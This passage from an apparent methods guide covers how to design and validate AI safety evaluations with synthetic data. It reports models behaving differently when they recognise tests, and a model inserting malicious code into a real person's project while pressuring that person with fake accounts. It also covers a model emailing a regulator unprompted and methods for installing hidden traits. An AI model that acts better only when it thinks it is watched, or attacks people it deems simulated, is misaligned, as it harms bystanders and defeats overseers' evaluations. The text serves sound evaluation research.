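Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to the user's opinion barely more often. This result is more convincing than the correlations because it comes from an intervention. It still depends on the assumption that an agreeable model, like an agreeable person, should give in more often. The behavioural tests were also artificial, so they can't show how the models would behave with real users.

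To add realism, the refund researcher should first let the assistant write its reply freely and keep the payment log as the measure, so that the outcome means the same thing in the bare and realistic scenarios. The researcher shouldn't ask the assistant whether it would pay without proof and treat the answer as a measure of its behaviour.

### Checking that generated material looks natural

Copying material from real use ensures that it looks real, but researchers often have to generate it instead, for instance when customers' order histories are private. Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *AvalancheBench*, a test for AI systems that analyse business data, using generated product reviews, advertisements and support documents. They deliberately made some of this material untidy. Half of the reviews are short and uninformative, and 16% of the support tickets refer to the wrong document.

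To check the result, they pair a generated item with one made by people, put the two in random order, and ask an expert in the field which is synthetic. They revise the generator and repeat the comparison until the experts do little better than guessing. The refund researcher could do this with staff who handle the shop's disputes, showing them one generated chat and one real chat at a time.

The description in *AvalancheBench* gives neither the number of comparisons nor the experts' final success rate. The number matters because a small sample leaves the true success rate uncertain. An expert who is right in 10 of 20 comparisons may be guessing, but the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%. With 100 of 200 right, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%.

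Repeating the check until it succeeds also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an expert can identify the synthetic chat 65% of the time, and the researcher accepts any batch of 20 in which the expert gets no more than 11 right. A single batch has a 24% chance of passing. After five batches, the chance that at least one has passed is 74%, even if the revisions made the synthetic chats no harder to identify. The researcher should therefore finish with a new, larger batch, preferably with experts who haven't seen the earlier ones.

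The researcher should also calculate the experts' success rate separately for each version of the scenario. If experts spot 50% of the generated chats without a claim of the manager's approval and 70% of those with one, the sentence making that claim makes the chat look less natural. The assistant might then respond to the awkward wording rather than the claim.

Convincing chats can still be wrong in other ways. Kłeczek and colleagues separately asked experts to confirm that a sample of items contained the intended information, because a revision that makes a review more natural may also remove the clue to which product it describes. They did not ask experts to check whether the proportions in the data were realistic. A set of refund chats could pass every pairwise comparison while containing false claims at ten times the shop's actual rate. The researcher would notice this only by comparing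 the whole set with real use. Simulated multi-turn conversations need further checks, because a simulated customer may write a convincing first message but then answer the assistant's questions as no real customer would.

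## Check whether the model recognises the test

The assistant may be able to tell a generated refund chat from a real one even when experts can't. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, the payment rate in the experiment won't match the rate at the shop, which is a failure of ecological validity. Internal validity suffers too if one version of the chat looks more like a test than the other.

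### How recognition produces a false effect

Suppose an assistant pays refunds in 40% of the chats it thinks are real and 10% of those it recognises as tests, whether or not the customer claims that a manager approved the refund. Customers who make this claim sound a little like characters in an exercise, so the assistant recognises 60% of the chats with the claim as tests, compared with 20% of those without it.

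| | No approval claimed | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in chats taken for real | 80% × 40% = 32% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| Payments in recognised tests | 20% × 10% = 2% | 60% × 10% = 6% |
| Measured payment rate | 34% | 22% |

The researcher would wrongly attribute the 12-percentage-point drop in payments to the manager's approval. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because the extra sentence did lower payments, but only by making the chat look like a test.

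Let *u* be the payment rate in chats taken for real and *r* the rate in recognised tests. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the shares of chats that the assistant recognises without and with the claim. When the claim itself has no effect,

measured difference = −(*q*₁ − *q*₀)(*u* − *r*)

which here is −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12.

If the assistant recognises half the chats in each version as tests, it pays 25% of the time in both. The comparison is then correct, but the level is 15 points too low. Equal recognition can still distort the comparison when the claim has an effect. If the claim raises the payment rate by 25 points in chats the assistant takes for real and has no effect in chats it recognises as tests, the measured effect is only 12.5 points.

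Discarding the chats in which the assistant recognises the test can create a new error, just as deleting refusals can. Suppose the assistant pays small refunds more readily than large ones, and the claim makes it suspect a test mainly when the refund is large. The remaining chats with the claim are then mostly about small refunds, so the claim seems to raise payments. Comparing only refunds of similar size would remove this error, but the researcher may not know which feature makes the assistant suspicious.

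*SayDo* (2026) tests models in chat and in control of a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. With that gap, a 40-point difference in recognition between conditions would create a false effect of 6 points. An obviously dangerous request might both arouse suspicion and lead to a refusal, so the gap doesn't establish that recognition made the model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer was to refuse, but still took the dangerous action.

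### Demand characteristics

Researchers who experiment on people have long worried about "demand characteristics", the cues that tell participants what a researcher hopes to find. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) opens with a 1908 remark that subjects cheerfully help the investigator by reporting whatever he is most eager to find. In one of Orne's studies, people kept tearing up paper for hours, an obviously pointless task, because they thought it was part of an experiment (Simply Psychology, *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*).

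The comparison with models is useful but imperfect, because a person who wants the experiment to succeed will tend to produce the expected effect, while a model that recognises a safety test may just behave more cautiously, whatever the hypothesis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Orne also devised a check in which he compared people under hypnosis with people who saw the same cues but only pretended to be hypnotised. If both groups behaved alike, the cues could explain what the hypnotised group did. The refund researcher can do something similar by showing each chat to a separate copy of the assistant, telling it the chat comes from an experiment, and asking what an assistant trying to do well in the experiment would decide. If these answers also show a 12-point fall, recognition could explain the original result. Orne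 called the method an approximation because it assumes that the real participants made full use of the cues, and the same limitation applies here.

### Evaluation awareness and simulation awareness

An assistant may recognise that someone is testing its conduct (evaluation awareness). It may also conclude that the shop and its money aren't real (simulation awareness). Evaluation awareness would probably make it stricter about refunds, while simulation awareness would probably make it more generous, because refunds wouldn't cost anyone real money.

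These biases can cancel out. Suppose the assistant pays 10% of the time when it thinks its conduct is being tested, 70% when it thinks the money is imaginary, and 40% otherwise. If each case makes up a third of the chats, the average is 40%, which happens to be the correct rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced both problems after an incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It also created fake accounts to press this person to accept the code. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as simulated.

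In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 fully simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and makes up the replies from the tools that the tested model calls. They explain that the test may overestimate how often a model would attack in real use if the model attacks because it thinks its targets are simulated, and may underestimate it if the model holds back because it recognises a test of its conduct.

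Both problems affect their comparison of models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs. Anthropic's newer models hardly ever tried, and Opus 5.5 never did, but these models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The refund example has the same problem, except that it compares two versions of a chat rather than two models.

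A model's statement that the environment is fake doesn't prove that this belief caused its behaviour. In another experiment, the investigators edited a summary of the July exercise to make it clearer that the target was a real person. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. The investigators suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Because models also falsely claim to be in a simulation during real use, the investigators recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model makes such claims.

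Researchers should therefore count the two kinds of awareness separately, but published scoring rules often combine them. *Value Leakage* (2026) and *Propensity Inference* (2026) both count any explicit mention of a simulation as evaluation awareness. When the *Propensity Inference* researchers read the flagged transcripts of models other than Claude, they found only false alarms and ambiguous cases.

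Better simulators reduce simulation awareness. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave the auditor simple tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as the short codes that identify a file's contents. They also told the auditor to rewrite a tool's reply when the tested model spotted a mistake in it. They still think simulation awareness may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Some of the mistakes GPT-6 Astra reported were real, including a fault in a simulated CAPTCHA, but others were its own miscounts. The refund researcher should at least check that the simulated shop's dates are in order and its totals add up.

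### Measuring recognition

The easiest measure is spoken suspicion, the share of runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. A second model usually scans the replies and reasoning for such remarks. This misses suspicion that the model doesn't write down or writes where the researcher can't read it. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated life-support system whose sensor clocks started at zero and whose crew members sometimes briefly vanished. After the researchers fixed such faults, the models no longer described their surroundings as a simulation in their reports, but the reasoning that some models produced alongside the reports still did.

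A model's internal activity can also show signs that it recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found such signs on about 26% of the problems in a programming test and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Most outside researchers can't measure this because they don't have access to the model's internals.

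In prompted classification, the researcher shows the model a finished transcript and asks whether it came from a test, so the measure doesn't depend on the model mentioning a test unprompted. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct unprompted in only 2% of runs, but when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. This shows that the model can recognise the test, but not that recognition influenced its decisions, because the question itself may have led it to consider the possibility.

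A prompted rate is also hard to interpret without the same rate for real transcripts. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests. If the refund assistant labels 45% of generated chats and 40% of the shop's real chats as tests, it can barely tell them apart.

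Kissane and colleagues prefer a third measure, the realism win rate. They pair a test transcript with a real one and ask a model acting as judge which is the test. They then repeat this with *N* real transcripts:

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real transcript) / *N*

A judge who can't tell them apart scores about 50%. In the main experiment, an auditor gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating. When the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

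The win rate depends on the judge and on the real transcripts used for comparison. If the tests contain harmful requests and the real sessions don't, the judge can pick out the tests by their subject. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests, though Gemini 3 Pro did this less. The refund researcher should therefore compare generated disputes with real disputes, not with customers' questions about delivery times.

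Measuring recognition, even perfectly, doesn't show whether it changes behaviour. In the programming tests, the more realistic material didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. That is some evidence that recognition mattered little there. However, the judge could still identify about two thirds of the tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain the situation is real.

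A payment rate averaged over tests and real chats doesn't show this either. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus the rate in contexts like real use, and prove that an average over the two doesn't determine it. An assistant that pays 10% of the time in tests and 40% in real use averages 25% over an equal mixture, the same as an assistant that pays 25% of the time in both. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is under the limit of 10%, but if the differential is −20 points, the rate in real use is 25%.

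The best evidence comes from changing recognition directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. In half the runs of each version, the refund researcher could tell the assistant that the chat is a test. The announcement might affect the assistant differently from a suspicion it formed without being told, but this is still better than sorting runs by what the model wrote about them, as a well-known 2025 study of blackmail did.

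### Task realism and environment realism

A model may recognise a test from the request itself or from its surroundings. A request has task realism if it occurs in real use. The surrounding prompts, tools and replies have environment realism if they look as they do in real use. A disputed refund is an ordinary request, but the model may still recognise the test if the payment system answers every query in the same cheerful prose.

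Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. To separate cues in the environment from cues in the task, they summarised the tasks from real programming sessions by AISI staff and had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment. Because the tasks matched, models could recognise the simulation only from its surroundings.

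When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance on these ordinary tasks, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage tests in the same environment were much easier to identify, and models often cited the high stakes as the reason. The sabotage tasks, rather than the simulated environment, made the tests recognisable to those models.

Realistic instructions and tools do little to make a test convincing if the task itself is implausible. In one test by Kissane and colleagues, a model learned that its operators would shut it down and had a chance to prevent this. Even with real instructions and tools, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real instructions and tools to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*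 reports a similar problem with conversations that test whether a model flatters its user. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not, because their plots and harmful subjects still made them recognisable as tests.

An unusual task doesn't always make a test misleading. Souly and colleagues point out in their case study that if the same tasks occur in real use, a model would suspect a test there too. Suppose the refund assistant pays 40% of the time when it suspects nothing and 10% when it suspects a test, and that it mistakes 10% of the shop's real chats for tests. Its payment rate at the shop is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%, so an experiment in which it never suspected a test would give a slight overestimate of 40%. An experiment should match the recognition rate in real use, even if that isn't zero. Replaying the openings of real conversations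 comes close to this, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

### Making tests more realistic at the expense of control

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri tests harder to recognise. They began with 149 seeds, each a written description of the situation the auditor should create and the behaviour it should look for.

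One method is a critique-and-refine loop, which runs before every action the auditor takes:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a customer's message or a tool's reply.
2. A copy of the tested model reads the conversation and the draft, and explains how to make them look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the tested model compares the two drafts and picks the one that looks more real. The winner goes through another round.

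In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds in parallel, and the winners then compete in a knockout. The auditor uses the overall winner and continues without seeing the critiques again.

The other method puts the tested model inside a real agent harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the commercial programming assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and intercepted the traffic between harness and model so that the auditor could still simulate the situation. The auditor already has less control here because, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Petri Dish*, the harness sets the system prompt and tools that the auditor would otherwise set.

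They measured the loop on all the seeds and the harness on 24 programming seeds, half of which were rewordings of the other half. The realism win rates were:

| Model | All seeds: original | All seeds: with loop | Programming seeds: original | Programming seeds: in harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
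| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The gains from the harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods on the programming seeds worked best for every model and raised GPT-5.5's figure to 9%. All these figures are still far below 50%.

Spoken suspicion made the improvement look much larger than the win rate did. In an earlier, 11-round version of the loop, spoken suspicion fell from 19% to under 1% for Opus 4.7, while the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. A researcher who measured only spoken suspicion would have thought the problem was solved.

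Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the Institute's check on ordinary tasks, starting each test with the first message of a real programming session. With either method alone, the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, much worse than the near-chance result in the Institute's case study. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the simulated environments and the real sessions also differed.

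The loop made the tests more realistic partly by making them less faithful to their purpose. A model judge scored how closely each test followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other models.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the trade-off between control and realism directly, whereas most of the earlier debate relied on general arguments or compared separate studies. They kept the seeds the same and varied the amount of refinement. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of refinement raised the win rate from 9% to 34% and lowered adherence from 0.89 to 0.79. Choosing among several drafts without any critique left adherence unchanged but barely improved realism.

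They also tested why GPT-5.5 lost so much adherence. The tested model normally acts as subject, critic and selector, so they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, using ten seeds prone to the problem. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 49% of its critiques took the test's specific goal into account, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. The critic's advice therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a better critic might reduce the loss.

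The gain in realism does not come entirely from abandoning the test. Win rates still rose among seeds whose adherence score fell by no more than half a point on the judge's original ten-point scale. However, selecting seeds by their results is a weaker check than preventing the drift, because the remaining seeds may be the ones that were easiest to make realistic.

The overall score for concerning behaviour also changed, rising for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and falling for GPT-5.5. These changes mix the effect of recognition with the effect of a different test. The first three models may have behaved better in the original tests because they recognised them, but the loop also made the tests longer, subtler and more gradual. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing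 and could not reach a human. The refined tests never created that situation.

Most of these results also depend on model judges that nobody has validated. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the judge of spoken suspicion with human labels on 65 transcripts, but had no such check for adherence, concerning behaviour or the realism win rate. At least one version of the suspicion judge had already flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison can reveal false alarms but not suspicion that every version missed. The realism judge is also the same model that criticised and selected the drafts, so part of the improvement may reflect what that model rates as realistic. Having human experts compare pairs of transcripts, as in *AvalancheBench*, would provide an independent check.

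A loop like this could easily ruin the refund experiment. The critic might remark that real customers rarely mention a manager so abruptly, and the auditor might then soften or remove the claim. The chat would look more natural but would no longer test the claim. The researcher can avoid this by refining only the rest of the chat, saving the text, and then adding either the manager's approval or the placebo sentence about the order number. The researcher still has to measure recognition separately for each version, because the claim itself may make the assistant suspect a test.

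## When the synthetic data are used for training

So far, the refund assistant's policy has come from its developer, and the researcher has had to infer it from behaviour. A researcher can also choose a policy and use generated chats to train it into a model. For example, the researcher could generate 5,000 refund chats, label each one "pay" if the customer claims a manager's approval and "refuse" otherwise, and fine-tune the assistant on them (that is, train the finished model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples). Because the researcher chose the rule, they can then check whether the assistant can describe it, whether the assistant applies the same rule to discounts, and whether an outside auditor can discover it.

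### Matched controls

Fine-tuning on these chats teaches the assistant the rule, but it also gives the assistant practice with refund disputes and one-word answers. A better control than the original assistant is therefore a second copy, fine-tuned on the same 5,000 chats with the same labels shuffled at random. Suppose the copy trained on the rule gives unauthorised discounts in 20% of new chats, the control copy in 12% and the original in 4%. The rule then accounts for only 8 of the 16 percentage points of increase over the original.

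In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether training on generated text reinforces a model's existing flaws. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take a shortcut and answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Zhang and Pavlick trained copies of Llama 2 on examples from a standard data set, on the same number of generated examples, and on generated examples selected so that the shortcut always worked. They then tested the models on questions designed to reveal whether they used the shortcut. The unselected generated examples usually helped a little less or hurt a little more than the standard ones, but they didn't consistently make the models worse. With the selected examples, accuracy on the questions where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero. This drop makes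 the negative result for the unselected examples more convincing, because it shows that the test could detect the harm.

Training on the same data can also produce copies that behave differently. If the discount rate varies between such copies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one rule-trained copy and one control has a standard error of about 7 points, however many chats the researcher runs. The researcher therefore has to train several copies of each kind.

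### Training in preferences and asking about them

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, then asked the models about their tendencies. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the models described these tendencies fairly accurately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can set risk tolerance quite precisely, since the model's choices closely matched preset targets.

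Plunkett and colleagues extended Betley's method from broad tendencies to numerical preferences:

1. They took 100 characters and gave each one a type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. For each character, they drew five random weights *wᵢ* between −100 and 100. An option's score is Σᵢ *wᵢoᵢ*, where *oᵢ* is its value on attribute *i*, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The character always picks the option with the higher score.
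3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. They gave each trained model 50 new choices per character and used regression to estimate the weights it was actually using.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the model ten times per character how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers.

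In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −38, and one with 0.3 and 0.7 scores 38, so he chooses the smaller flat with the higher ceiling. Common sense wouldn't help a model guess the weights, because they were as likely to favour small flats as large ones. The separate conversations also prevented the models from inferring their preferences from their own earlier choices.

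The training worked, since the weights the models used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights they reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 and 0.50. As a control, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, whose answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The accuracy of the trained models' reports therefore came from the fine-tuning rather than from general knowledge about what people like. That accuracy was still limited, since a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used.

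This result doesn't establish that the models examined their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models on choices may, as a side effect, have taught them to give matching descriptions.

Further training the models to report weights accurately for some characters raised the correlations for other characters to about 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained in, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence that a finding about installed preferences carries over to preferences from ordinary training. But the weights for the new characters were not random, so common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports. The extra training may partly have taught the models to express common sense as numbers.

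The main result also depends on the model and on how the researcher trains it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the design on openly available Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Models of every size learned the choices well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. In a separate run with that model, an early checkpoint already chose well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights) but reported badly (0.25 with the weights it used). By a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who had stopped early or used only a small model would have concluded that models can't describe preferences learned this way.

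A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained all of them.

They also built 32 matched pairs of models to look for an internal sign of accurate reporting. The two models in each pair learned a new character's preferences from the same data with the same settings, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. In the accurate reporters, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the other models). However, all 32 pairs used the same two checkpoints, which differ in both training length and reporting accuracy, so either difference could explain the result. Using more starting checkpoints might separate these explanations, which adding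 pairs from the same two would not do.

### Invented names and the reversal curse

Invented facts provide another kind of control, because they can't have appeared in a model's earlier training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used them to test whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They made up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its original order. They added 30 more facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

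| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description it had seen only after the name, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training a model to continue text from left to right trains it to predict B after A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

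Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. This fits the reversal curse, but they call the evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, which may have included some of these facts in both orders. The experiment with invented names shows the cause clearly, but it is weak evidence of how often models fail on real facts, where GPT-4 still succeeded a third of the time.

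*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) used invented facts for the same reason and concluded that they make it possible to "simulate how these models acquire knowledge during pretraining". But fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is very different from pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text, and Berglund and colleagues list this as a limitation. In this case the finding does seem to carry over, since they cite one study that found the same failure in models trained from scratch and another that found signs of it in pre-training.

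Later work has narrowed the claim. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the reversal failure with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then invented a system of 110 categories with nonsense names, based on the relations between real animals and objects. After fine-tuning on this system, the model did better than chance on reversals. They suggest that related facts helped it infer the answer. For instance, "eagles have wings" could help a model that has read "birds include eagles" to conclude that eagles are birds. Isolating the original facts made them easy to control, but it may also have made the failure more complete than it would be for facts that people actually write about.

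The reversal curse also depends on the training method. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found accuracy on reversals near 0% with ordinary left-to-right training. When they hid words and trained similar models to restore them, accuracy rose to between 17% and 99.5%, depending on the data. It fell to 0% if the training never required the model to predict the first-named item. The models' internal activity suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries, although this analysis could miss more complicated links. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy that keeps left-to-right training and changes only the data.

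### What a cheaper experiment measures

König and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as two full training runs that differ in one respect. If *R* is the rest of the training recipe and *y* the outcome, the effect is

E[*y* with the change | *R*] − E[*y* without the change | *R*]

Training a small model in place of a large one alters *R*, so it threatens external validity. The substitution sometimes works very well, as when small models predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters using a thousandth of the computing power. But König and colleagues cite cases where predictions failed once the mix of training data changed. A small model also cannot show a behaviour that appears only in large ones, and the accurate self-reports in the Qwen models may be such a behaviour.

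Using fine-tuning as a stand-in for pre-training threatens construct validity because it changes the manipulation being tested. Suppose the researcher suspects that the refund assistant defers to managers because of forum posts in its pre-training data. Fine-tuning a copy on 5,000 such posts makes it pay refunds more often. This shows that the posts can produce the behaviour when they are concentrated at the end of training, but not that they produced it when scattered among billions of other documents in pre-training.

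The overestimate of privacy leakage mentioned earlier arises because the model is trained repeatedly on the private data, which makes it remember more, and is tested straight afterwards. A model usually forgets documents it saw early in pre-training. A developer who relies on the result may give up some of the model's performance to prevent an unlikely leak.

An alternative is to put the invented material into a single full training run. The researcher writes 1,000 documents, includes a random 500, then tests the model on both halves and compares the results. The treatment is still real training, but König and colleagues warn of interference, because all the documents change the same parameters. An included document about Macbeth's refund might also teach the model something about Thor's refund, which is described in an excluded document. Adding many documents also changes the training recipe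 under study.

### Installed traits and ordinary training

Researchers often call a model with a deliberately installed trait a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice, and use it to test tools for finding hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of installation matters. They installed harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models of about a billion parameters each, using up to seven methods per quirk. In one method, they built the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's original training. They tuned the training so that a model showed a given quirk about equally often whichever method they used.

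The tools' success still varied widely. One tool is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only about 11% of the time when the quirk was part of normal training. Some of this gap may come from the type of training, since the average also includes models trained to copy example answers, while the version with the quirk in normal training learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Diluting the quirk with an equal amount of unrelated text, which is a common way to try to make training more realistic, made the quirk harder for this tool to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two.

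Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model that had learned to answer only yes or no about buying cars and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A refund assistant trained on one-word labels might fail to describe its rule for the same reason. If the copy with shuffled labels also stopped giving explanations, this would reveal the problem.

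Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 19 models share only three quirks. Still, more natural models may be easier to interpret with this tool, while quirks mixed into normal training were harder to find with the other tool, so researchers can't apply a standard correction for unnatural training.

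To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's:

new parameters = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × trained

A smaller *q* preserves more of the original model but weakens the installed behaviour. They also recommend reporting how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, how much general knowledge and chat quality the model has lost, and how easily its reasoning and activations can be told apart from the original's.

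These studies compare different ways of deliberately installing a trait, including mixing it into normal training. A trait that nobody intended may behave differently. The refund researcher should therefore install the rule in several ways and then return to the original assistant. The earlier experiments have already measured how it responds to a manager's approval. If the assistant's own account of how it weighs approval, amount and receipt matches those measurements, the finding from the trained copies has passed a test on a policy that nobody installed for the study.

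## Compare the result with real use

The refund researcher's balanced design gives small, medium and large refunds equal weight, but the shop's customers won't ask for them equally often. The researcher can correct for this without running the assistant again if the shop can count its disputes by size. It takes more work to find out whether the assistant behaves the same way in real chats as it did in the generated ones.

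### Reweighting the cells

Suppose claiming a manager's approval raises the share of refunds paid by 30 percentage points for small refunds, 10 for medium ones and 2 for large ones (simpler figures than in the earlier table). The researcher wants to apply this result to two shops, one selling phone accessories and the other furniture.

| Refund | Effect of the claim | Balanced design | Accessories shop | Furniture shop |
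|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 points | 33.3% | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 10 points | 33.3% | 15% | 15% |
| Large | 2 points | 33.3% | 5% | 80% |
| Average effect | | 14 points | 25.6 points | 4.6 points |

The last row weights each effect by its share of disputes:

average effect in real use = Σₓ P(*x*) · τ(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of real disputes with features *x*, and τ(*x*) is once more the effect of the claim at *x*.

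A smaller average effect can still mean a larger loss. If the three sizes are £15, £90 and £450, the claim adds £5.40 to the average payout per dispute at the accessories shop and £8.78 at the furniture shop.

The right weights also depend on the question. To estimate what customers' claims of approval cost a shop now, the researcher needs the mix of refunds among customers who make such claims. Predicting what would happen if every customer learned to make such a claim requires the mix of refunds across all disputes.

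A balanced design is less precise than one that matches the shop. For the accessories shop, it needs about twice as many chats as a design with 80% small refunds to reach the same standard error, assuming equal variability in each cell and ignoring differences between templates. But the researcher can reuse the balanced results for the furniture shop. Neither design helps with disputes the generator never produced, such as one over £2,000, because there is no measured effect to weight.

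Reweighting also assumes that the effect in each cell is the same in real chats as in generated ones. The experiment can't test this, since it contains no real chats. Suppose customers of the accessories shop bury the claim in long messages, and the real effects are only 10, 6 and 2 points. The true average is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 9 points. The reweighted estimate of 25.6 is further from that than the unweighted estimate of 14.

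### When an effect carries over

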